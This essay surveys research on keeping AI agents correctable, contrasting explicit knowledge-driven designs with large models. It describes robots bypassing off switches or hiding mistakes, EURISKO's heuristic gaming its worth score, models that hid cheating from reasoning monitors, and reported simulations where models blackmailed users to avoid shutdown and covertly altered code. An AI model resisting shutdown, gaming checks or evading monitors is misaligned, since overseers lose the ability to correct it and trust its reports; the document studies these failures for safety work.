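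The robot does best by deferring to him, because he will stop the plan exactly when it would do harm. Its incentive to leave the switch alone is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is always positive if the robot thinks its plan could be good or bad and the person always chooses correctly.

A robot that is certain the plan is worth +10 expects +10 whether it acts or defers to the owner, so it gains nothing by deferring. If there is any chance that the owner will stop it by mistake, it does better to bypass him.

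Real owners make mistakes. Suppose the old man chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring to him is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 percent sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will defer only if he is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. In this simple version, the robot defers only when its owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

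That rule is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a very capable robot might wrongly conclude that its owner is like the toddler. The rule is also awkward for Zhu, who wants agents that know people's values well. The more confident an agent becomes that it knows them, the less reason it has in this game to accept correction.

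The robot must also treat the owner's decision as evidence about what is good for him. If its causal model gives him a fixed chance of pressing the switch, regardless of whether the robot's plan is good for him, deferring is never better than the better of the other two options. The robot that hid the broken vase had a model like this, which included the chance that its owner would switch it off but not the possibility that he might have a good reason.

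A robot that is less sure of what its owner wants than its evidence warrants will also be less useful to him, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. In the game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what he wants in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot is wrong about its owner

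Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when the robot's uncertainty is based on a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what to value from a person's behaviour.

Carey's example is abstract, but his numbers also fit a robot choosing between two painkillers for its owner. The strong one is worth +2 to the half of people it helps and −50 to the half it harms. The mild one is worth +1 to everyone. The robot doesn't know which half its owner belongs to, but it can learn this from his instructions. In 10 percent of robots, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot calculates +54 where it should calculate −50.

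A faulty robot prefers the strong painkiller whichever kind of person its owner is, so nothing he tells it can change its choice. It gives him the harmful drug in 5 percent of cases (10 percent × 50 percent). These cases lower the average value by 2.5, more than the robots gain in all the others, so the average is −1.05 even with the best possible instructions. A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. Carey notes that mistaken initial beliefs about what people want can cause the same problem.

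He then tries several repairs, starting with a switch that overrides the robot's decision. The owner can then ask for the mild painkiller and shut the robot down if it starts to disobey, which raises the average to +0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down also fails, because it makes the robots that aren't faulty shut down too.

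Engineers could instead give the robot exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. But then small incentives determine whether it accepts shutdown. It accepts if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids the switch if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

Another of Carey's examples is a particular problem for designs that use explicit symbols. An agent has a single term for two different actions, one better and one worse. It watches a person repeatedly choose the better action and predicts every choice correctly, because its term covers both actions, but then always performs the worse one. If the household robot used one symbol for both "switch off" and "pause", its record of the owner's commands could look perfect to an inspector even though the robot never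 switches off.

Carey concludes that shutdown should work even if designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. He wants a small, simple module, ideally with verified code, that can override everything else. The agent must also have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and some incentive to keep it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the person never requests it needlessly and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The proof doesn't cover a person who presses the switch by mistake, or one who has noticed a gas leak that the agent has missed.

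### Goals that outlive their purpose

The robot's goals may also change after it leaves the factory. Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a good test case because it uses explicit logic. Wang designed it assuming that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing power. If NARS has goal A and a belief that B leads to A, it can derive B as a new goal. It keeps a score for how desirable B is, given the other goals it has considered, and pursues B if the score is high enough.

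In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that NARS treats a derived goal independently of the goal it came from. Suppose a robot running NARS has the goal of keeping its owner healthy and believes that closed windows prevent colds. It derives the goal of keeping the windows closed, which grows strong through repeated use over the winter. In a July heatwave, the robot may still keep the windows closed, although this now endangers the owner's health. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and compares it to the way people come to enjoy art or games for their own sake, even if these activities originally served some other purpose.

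Wang considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system. Remembering where every goal came from would take too many resources, and a derived goal often remains useful after the original goal is gone. Designers could allow only goals that provably agree with the original ones, but in his view the result would be an ordinary computer program with no intelligence.

If Wang is right, an overseer can't predict what an agent will pursue a year later by reading its original values. Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) adds that such a system cannot keep a complete record of how it derived its goals. An engineer who finds the goal "keep the windows closed" might be unable to trace it back to a belief about colds. The system would lack the kind of log that made faults in rule-based programs easy to find.

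*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Bowen Xu, 2026) shows that a derivation in the logic behind NARS can also go wrong at the first step. In its example, the system must avoid getting hurt, so its designers give it the goal "not hurt". The system believes that pressing a button is followed by "not hurt" 90 percent of the time, but by "hurt" 70 percent of the time when a light is on. The sensible choice is to leave the button alone, especially when the light is on. But the system concludes that it should press the button because pressing usually leads to "not hurt", and it may do so even when the light is on because 90 is more than 70.

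The notation does not distinguish avoiding an event from pursuing its absence. Bowen Xu suggests a separate kind of statement, an "anti-goal", for things to avoid. He could find the fault by analysing the logic before it hurt anyone, which is an advantage of explicit designs. But the goal "not hurt" would have looked safe to anyone who read it.

Wang agrees with Omohundro that an agent will very likely develop goals such as protecting itself and gathering resources, but he denies that it must pursue them regardless of its other goals. People also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued without limit, and they usually balance these against other goals. Wang therefore wants to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

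In a later chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang proposes educating the system. Teachers would control its early experience, as parents do with a child, before releasing it into the world. They could also copy the memory of a well-educated system into others. Wang admits that education is not guaranteed to work, because nobody can fully control the experience of a complex system.

He defended this view in Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a non-profit AI safety institute, replied that an advanced agent would try to keep its final goals because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. Both possibilities are bad for control. If Wang is right, an agent's good values may lose their influence, and if Muehlhauser is right, it may defend bad ones against correction. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that educated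 children generally grow up to be average people, not villains, and another asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving an agent explicit goals about its own goals, which would keep those goals stable or limit how fast they change while the agent rewrites itself. This could reduce goal drift, but stability helps only if the goals were right to begin with or people can still change them.

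### A guard outside the agent

BIGAI's own researchers do not rely on built-in values alone to keep an agent under control. Peng and colleagues call independent controls on the agent "essential". If they are right, much of the control comes from these measures rather than from the agent's values, and the measures, like Zhu's cage, could also be applied to a large model.

Peng and colleagues don't explain how the guard would work, and their argument for self-driven agents suggests that it would be hard to build. A rule-based guard would have the same gaps as a rule-based robot. It could block every task it doesn't recognize, but then the robot would have to wait for permission in the emergencies where Peng and colleagues want it to act independently. A guard that could judge unfamiliar tasks well would need much of the agent's intelligence, and people would then have to worry about controlling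 the guard too.

An explicit design makes the guard's job easier in one way, because the robot could submit its task's starting and target states before acting. The guard could then reject any task whose target state has the charging cable out of the owner's reach. This works only if the robot describes the target state completely and takes no actions outside its declared tasks.

### Less agency or less control

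Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more drastic solution in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world and take no actions of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It could also check another AI's proposed actions, estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high.

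Like Zhu's, this proposal emphasises explanation and causal models, but it excludes the agents he calls for, which set their own tasks. In the old man's flat, a Scientist AI could warn a carer that he was likely to miss his pills, but it couldn't bring them to him, so it would lack much of what makes a household robot useful. The proposal also doesn't prevent anyone from connecting the system to a program that acts on its answers, and together they would form an agent.

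In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, accepts self-directed agents and gives up on fully controlling them. He contrasts safety attributes, such as obedience and honesty, with performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. He argues that a robot nursing-home attendant would need every performance attribute he lists to be useful, and that these would also enable it to deceive, disobey and cause harm. He thinks the best people can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone affected by an agent finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time.

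Even rare unacceptable decisions add up. If 99.99 percent of a robot's decisions are acceptable and it makes 1,000 a day, it will make an unacceptable one about every ten days. A million such robots would make 100,000 a day. Minai points out that people accept occasional bad behaviour from each other and from trained animals. But a person or a dog can usually do only limited damage.

Minai's remedies resemble those of the Chinese programs. He wants agents to be more brain-like and to learn values in stages, as children do, so that people and agents can understand each other better. Yet he thinks people will not fully control even these agents, and he calls adding kill switches to them "both counterproductive and futile". He expects millions or billions of them to operate on their own, learn continuously and perhaps outthink people.

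His pessimism about switches goes further than his argument supports. He claims that any generally intelligent agent needs a basic drive for self-preservation, but he bases this mainly on an analogy with animals, which evolved without designers. A robot might need to avoid falling down the stairs without needing to resist its owner. Even if switches fail against the most capable agents, they could still stop many weaker ones.

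### Writing deference into the values

Zhu's side has a good reply to the shutdown problem. If designers can write values into an agent, they can include deference to people and uncertainty about what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to make agents more corrigible. Designers can make an agent indifferent to certain events, such as shutdown, make it behave as if those events will never happen, or make it uncertain about its objective, as in the off-switch game.

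An explicit design could make these measures easier to check. Engineers could see that the robot gives its plan for the letters a 60 percent chance of pleasing its owner. They could also cap its confidence at 80 percent, so that in the simple version of the game it would keep deferring to an owner who is wrong less than 20 percent of the time. Both steps would be harder with a large model.

Designers could also rank obedience to a shutdown command above all other values, instead of adding it to a weighted sum. The 10,000 points for staying on would then make no difference once the owner gave the command. Deference is unlikely to emerge if designers leave it out. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a "no-go" result for agents that simply maximize expected reward, in a setting where an agent gets no reward after shutdown and some disasters still earn a positive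 reward.

However, a rule about obeying commands applies only once a command is given. The robot could follow the rule perfectly and still hide the broken vase so that its owner has no reason to switch it off. Designers would need further rules against deceiving the owner, blocking the switch or building a second robot without a switch. They would also have to define each forbidden act well enough for the robot to recognize cases nobody had described.

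*The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) describes a robot that forms its own goals while a user watches it and gradually refines the purposes behind them. Designers could then leave some decisions about the robot's values for later, because the user could correct a bad value after seeing what it led to. But each correction works only if the robot allows it, so the robot must defer to the user from the start.

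If the robot accepts correction and shutdown, its owner can stay in control even when it has misunderstood some of his values. Zhu's argument would then depend less on the robot's values matching people's and more on the robot accepting correction when they don't. Developers can also try to train a large model to accept correction. The explicit design would be safer if engineers could confirm that its written rule for accepting correction governs what the robot does, even after it learns new goals.

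## Neural networks and learning inside knowledge-driven designs

A rule such as "if the owner says stop, switch off" works only if the robot can recognise its owner and the word "stop", and robots usually use neural networks to do this. Many of the advantages claimed for explicit designs therefore depend on the network's outputs meaning what they appear to mean.

### Knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power

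Third-generation AI deliberately combines readable knowledge with neural networks. The fullest account of the program is *迈向第三代人工智能* (2020), by Zhang Bo and his Tsinghua colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang. An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, followed in 2023.

In their account, first-generation AI used knowledge, algorithms and computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had rules drawn from 700,000 master games and could examine 200 million moves a second. Second-generation AI replaced the knowledge with data. One version of Google's Go program AlphaGo learned from about a hundred million games against itself, without human expertise. Third-generation AI would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together.

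Their case against relying on data alone rests largely on their own experiments with image classifiers. One network identified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39 percent confidence. The researchers then made ten small changes to the pixels, each calculated to increase the network's error. People could not see the difference, but the network identified the altered photograph as a dog with 99.99 percent confidence. In another network, they found a unit that responded most strongly to a small fragment of a bird's head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar fragment activated the same unit, and the network labelled them birds. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would name it as a part, such as a wing.

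Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of combining symbols with neural networks, and recommend pursuing both. In the "dual-space" model, one part holds symbols and rules, and the other holds vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes from images and sound. The system has to convert the vectors into symbols, for instance by finding legs, a head and a tail and combining them into "dog". An engineer could read the rules about dogs, but not the step that turned pixels into a leg.

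The "single-space" model turns everything into vectors, including words and written facts. This makes good use of computing power, but words lose much of their meaning in the conversion and hardly anything stays readable. Engineers then need tools that explain the network after the fact, and Zhang and colleagues question whether such explanations match what happens inside it. They also try to build meaning into the network during training, for example by pushing an image network's features toward topics taken from accompanying text. Their final "triple-space" model combines the two approaches, with two kinds of vectors between the camera and a set of readable symbols.

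Zhang and colleagues promise that once symbols emerge from perception, the problems of explanation and robustness will be fundamentally solved. In an ordinary program, a symbol such as "dog" has a meaning only because people assign one. The researchers want machines to acquire meanings themselves, through their senses and actions, but acknowledge that they can't yet say whether those meanings would match people's. This weakens the promise, because if the meanings differ, an overseer will misunderstand the word "dog".

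### What RealAI protects against

The company RealAI has turned part of this program into a product. According to China Daily, its "Safe, Reliable, and Controllable" AI platform builds on Zhang's theory and has technical support from Tsinghua. The platform covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them, detects deepfakes, and offers "privacy computing", which lets organisations analyse data without exposing it. Its users include government bodies, financial firms and operators of critical infrastructure. China Daily's description is promotional and gives no test results.

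These services deal with people who abuse AI or data. Better defences would help against a burglar who sticks a printed pattern on the pill box to make the robot misidentify it. But no attacker is involved when the robot locks the study before its owner can reach the off switch. The robot has correctly recognised the owner, the door and the switch, and more robust perception would only make its plan more likely to work.

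Attack resistance does matter for control in one case: a guard that checks an agent's plans may itself contain a neural network, and a capable agent might find inputs that fool it. However, Zhang and colleagues, whose team won a 2017 competition for defences against such inputs, admit that new attacks have quickly broken many of these defences.

### The ambulance and the pedestrian

A neuro-symbolic system can give correct answers and obey all its rules even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) explain it using the example of a self-driving car in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

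Suppose a self-driving car has a neural network that detects whether the camera image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and a fixed rule that stops the car if either is present. Labelling every object in every image is expensive, so the engineers train the network only on whether the car should have stopped. The network could then learn to identify pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car would still take the right action on every image, so training would not correct the swap, even with more images of the same kind.

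The engineers then install the network in an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network detects the red light but not the pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on and its log shows that the rule was applied correctly.

The robot in the old man's flat could fail in the same way. If its rule is to leave medicine and food on the table, its network can confuse the two for years without causing harm. Then his daughter adds a rule to throw out food after a week, and the robot throws out his pills. Explicit designs were attractive partly because engineers could change one entry without disturbing the rest. Here the daughter's rule is sensible and the old rule is unchanged, but adding her rule makes the network's existing error harmful.

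Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be the true situation, α(g) the situation that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a situation into an action. The network gets every action right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Every α that satisfies this, apart from the correct one, is a shortcut. The car can meet four situations: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. The network must report "neither" correctly, because that is the only situation in which the car may go. It can report each of the other three as any of those three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible networks, of which 26 are shortcuts, and engineers cannot tell from the car's actions alone which one they have.

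Experiments confirm that such shortcuts are common. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two handwritten digits, with only the sums as feedback. Although the training data contained every pair of digits, between 83 and 100 percent of the systems that added accurately had learned a shortcut. When the researchers forced the network to process each digit separately, the figure fell to zero. But shortcuts returned when they trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs. One system then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

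They also tested a system whose design guaranteed that its outputs obeyed the safety rules. On real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, it scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised its concept score to 60.5 but lowered its action score to 68.2. A manufacturer that compared the two versions by action score alone would choose the first, even though its explanations were worse.

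### Finding and removing shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. But according to the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), the labels must in the worst case cover every combination of concepts. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, that is more than two million combinations. Developers could use a large model to label them, but the overview cites evidence that such models get some basic visual concepts wrong. Using one would also make the readable design depend on the kind of model its proponents distrust.

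Engineers can instead train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. In one of the 2023 experiments, systems that learned only from sums got almost none of the digits right, but those that had to predict both sums and products scored at least 98.3. Training the car's network on the ambulance rule from the start could expose the swap in the same way. But engineers would have to foresee which distinctions will matter later, and Peng and colleagues want self-directed agents because nobody can foresee every situation.

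*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. The network classifies something as a pedestrian or not by how closely it resembles the pedestrian examples. This works well if the examples of each concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. Researchers had tried four of the overview's ten remedies on the driving data, including this one and full labelling, and none had removed every shortcut.

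If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least flag that a concept is doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces a method that trains several networks to reach the right answers in different ways and averages their concept predictions. If one network swaps pedestrians and red lights and another doesn't, the average is uncertain about both but still confident about green lights. A robot could stop and ask when a concept is uncertain.

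Many systems cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because they treat their concepts as independent. Suppose a system's rules require exactly one of two digits to be a 1, but the system has no evidence about which. It should give each possibility a 50 percent chance. If it treats the digits as independent and gives each a 50 percent chance of being 1, it also gives a 25 percent chance to both being 1, which the rules exclude. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that such a system may become confident in the wrong reading.

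Explicit rules allow one check that has no direct equivalent for a large model. Before training, engineers can test whether the rules leave only one meaning for each concept. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, built a program that does this. For example, if four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two add up to 3, then eight assignments of the digits satisfy the rules, and seven of them are shortcuts. Labelling the output for 1 leaves two assignments, and labelling the output for 0 as well leaves only the correct one.

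When Takemura and colleagues' program finds alternatives, it can add constraints until none are left. But they prove that the check is "coNP-complete", and no known method for such problems stays fast on every large set of rules. The check could therefore be slow for a household robot, which might have thousands of concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that engineers can treat shortcuts that differ only by a relabelling as one fault, which may reduce the work. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) greatly reduced shortcuts by changing the architecture to match each network output to exactly one logical statement, though they tested this on handwritten digits.

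All these checks rely on people supplying the rules. An agent that also learned its rules could get both the concepts and the rules wrong in ways that cancel out. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of a system that decides whether the sum of two digits is odd, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is right on all its training data, which never has an even digit followed by an odd one. Given such a pair, it answers −1. Labelling the concepts is not always enough, because a system can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

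### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept's score may carry information beyond what the concept's name suggests, even when the name is roughly accurate. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and then makes its decision from those scores. This is meant to let a radiologist read the reasons for a diagnosis and correct any that are wrong.

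Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to score each remaining digit on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer was always no, so the concepts contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, which received only the two scores, learned to tell odd from even with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because small differences between the scores reflected the digit's overall shape. The first network was trained only to score the two concepts, so it had not learned to pass on this information to help the second.

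This is called leakage, and it gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the right answer depended on three facts, but the model had named concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two could rank a positive case above a negative one 87.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The model scored 99.9 percent, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third fact. If the household robot scores a box 0.02 for "packaging" and 0.03 for "medicine", its owner will read both as "no", but the planner may be acting on the difference between the two scores.

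*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a remedy in which designers round every score to yes or no. Rounding removes the small differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about the data.

Newer designs may leak less. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the answer. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an older design leaked strongly. But a good leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero for leakage because it made its predictions from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts did not explain its decisions.

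*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model with no concept for "scales", for example, will be bad at recognising reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. The paper proposes training models so that their answers still improve when an expert corrects the concepts. This is a sensible standard for a medical assistant working in familiar conditions alongside an expert. It is less reassuring for an agent in a new situation, because Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely weaken such corrections when conditions differ from those in training.

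### EURISKO takes the credit

A system can also learn the wrong thing without any neural network. Before starting Cyc, Doug Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb, in readable symbols. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for the space-battle game Traveller and won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

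In a 1983 paper on EURISKO, Lenat described a new heuristic that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. He examined it but could not see what was so good about it. After watching it run, he worked out that whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is specification gaming, satisfying the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Lenat wanted heuristics that led to discoveries, but the program measured this by which names were on the list, and a heuristic could change the list. The fault was in the scoring method, so a design made entirely of explicit rules can have it too. A household robot that learned its own rules and scored them by counting "owner helped" entries in a log could end up with a rule that writes those entries.

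Readable code helped Lenat see exactly how the heuristic had gained its score, which would have been much harder to discover from the parameters of a neural network. But he looked at it because its score was so high, and he still had to watch it run. A heuristic that took a little credit now and then might have gone unnoticed.

Deleting the heuristic would not have solved the problem, because EURISKO could write another like it. The heuristics could also change the program's own code, including any safeguards Lenat added, so he put a small part of the code where they could not modify it. Carey's proposal for a simple shutdown module that overrides everything else also relies on limiting what the learning part can change.

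### Guarantees that survive perception and learning

Engineers can prove that a car will stop whenever its network outputs "pedestrian", but they have to test the network to learn how often it misses one. A formal check of the whole system does not remove the need for this testing if it uses the network's own concept of "pedestrian". For the swapped network, whose "pedestrian" concept refers to red lights, a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrians" would be a proof about red lights.

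The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues makes a similar distinction. A system with reasoning shortcuts can be accurate on familiar tasks and obey its rules, but people can't safely reuse its concepts or trust its explanations. Zhu's argument depends on both reusable concepts and trustworthy explanations, because he wants agents that handle tasks nobody defined in advance and that people control by understanding them. ValuePlanner has another gap because a language model proposes its goals and the planner checks only whether it can reach them.

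When an agent learns new rules, engineers have to repeat their proofs, except those about parts the agent cannot change, such as EURISKO's protected code. The guarantees that hold up best don't rely on learned concepts such as "owner" or "stop". The motor controller can limit the force of the robot's arm, and an off switch can cut the power directly. A button wired to the battery therefore protects the old man better than a readable rule telling the robot to switch off when he says so, as long as the robot can't keep him from reaching the button.

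## Large models by comparison: how well they can be read and steered

An off button wired to the battery works just as well on a robot that runs on a large model. The two designs differ in how well people can find out why the robot acts as it does and change its behavior without cutting the power. Research on both has advanced since Zhu published his essay in 2023, so his argument has to hold against the large models of late 2026.

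### How a large model gets its values

In training from human feedback, the raters' preferences reach the model through a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the scores to their choices using the formula

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose the household robot's model proposes two plans for clearing the kitchen table. The plan that leaves the pill box in place scores 3, and the plan that throws it away scores 1. The formula predicts that raters will prefer the first plan 88 percent of the time. Further training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. But the score reflects what raters liked, so a robot could also raise it by falsely reporting that it had checked the box.

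Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also uses written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the original method. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using a principle, such as one about avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers, then have a model, instead of human raters, choose the better of two answers according to the principles.

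Anyone can read such principles, just as anyone can read ValuePlanner's seven values. But ValuePlanner's language model receives the weights of those values each time it proposes goals. The principles affect a large model mainly through training, which changes its parameters, so developers have to test whether the training worked.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can sometimes trace a single answer through the network. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". To see how, they replaced parts of the model with a substitute network whose units, called features, are easier to label. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". They also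 found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested this account by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step helped cause the original answer, because a label that merely sounded right would not have let them predict the effect of the swap.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network doesn't reproduce everything in the original. An engineer reading a rule-based program's trace doesn't need a substitute, because the trace records the steps the program itself took.

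### What individual neurons do

Researchers used substitutes because they thought a model's own parts were too tangled to read. A neuron in an LLM computes one number from the text so far, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

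Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that image network had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarizes Cammarata's claim about language models as being that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata calls the original essay a working hypothesis.

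Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that is active in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both, though judged only by what activates it, it would seem to mix hacking and religion. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already traced circuits directly through neurons, without a substitute network.

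These findings are evidence against Zhu's claim that large models are inherently uninterpretable, but they don't show that anyone can now read a large model the way an engineer reads a rule base.

One difficulty with large models is the number of parts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that only a small share of neurons matters for any one token. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5 percent in the largest Gemma 3 model, against 37.9 percent in the smallest), but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone who knows what each neuron adds still has to work out how thousands of them together produce a plan to lock the study. DEC's staff had a similar problem with XCON's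 readable rules.

Large models are also harder to edit than explicit designs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examines models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An engineer who wants ValuePlanner's planner to know nothing about locks can delete the entries about them, but an engineer who tries to remove knowledge from a large model might wrongly believe it is gone.

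The same piece reports that steering models through their neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For now, they are one useful tool among several. Shone and Dunlap tested them on open models, not on the strongest commercial ones.

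### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. For an overseer, this written reasoning is the closest thing a large model has to a rule-based program's trace. If the household robot writes "he is going to the switch, so lock the study first", a monitoring program can stop the robot before it reaches the door.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that could read the first model's reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only its actions. The experiment also showed that training against bad reasoning can destroy the evidence an overseer needs. The researchers penalized the model whenever its reasoning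 revealed a plan to cheat, and after enough of this training it stopped writing about cheating but still cheated.

Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such penalty. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are old, and the figures may be different for current ones.

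Developers don't always protect written reasoning from training pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has a section on the company exposing written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

An explicit planner has an advantage here if it can act only on the plan it has produced, because a large model can act on considerations that never appear in its text. The advantage is smaller if the planner's concepts are learned, since the word "pedestrian" in its plan might refer to a red light.

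### Cheating, deception and broken instructions

Plenty of evidence supports the proponents' worry about large models. In 2025, researchers reported simulations in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In a 2026 update on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe further simulations where AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers designed these situations to provoke trouble, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they do in ordinary use.

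Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when the testers asked.

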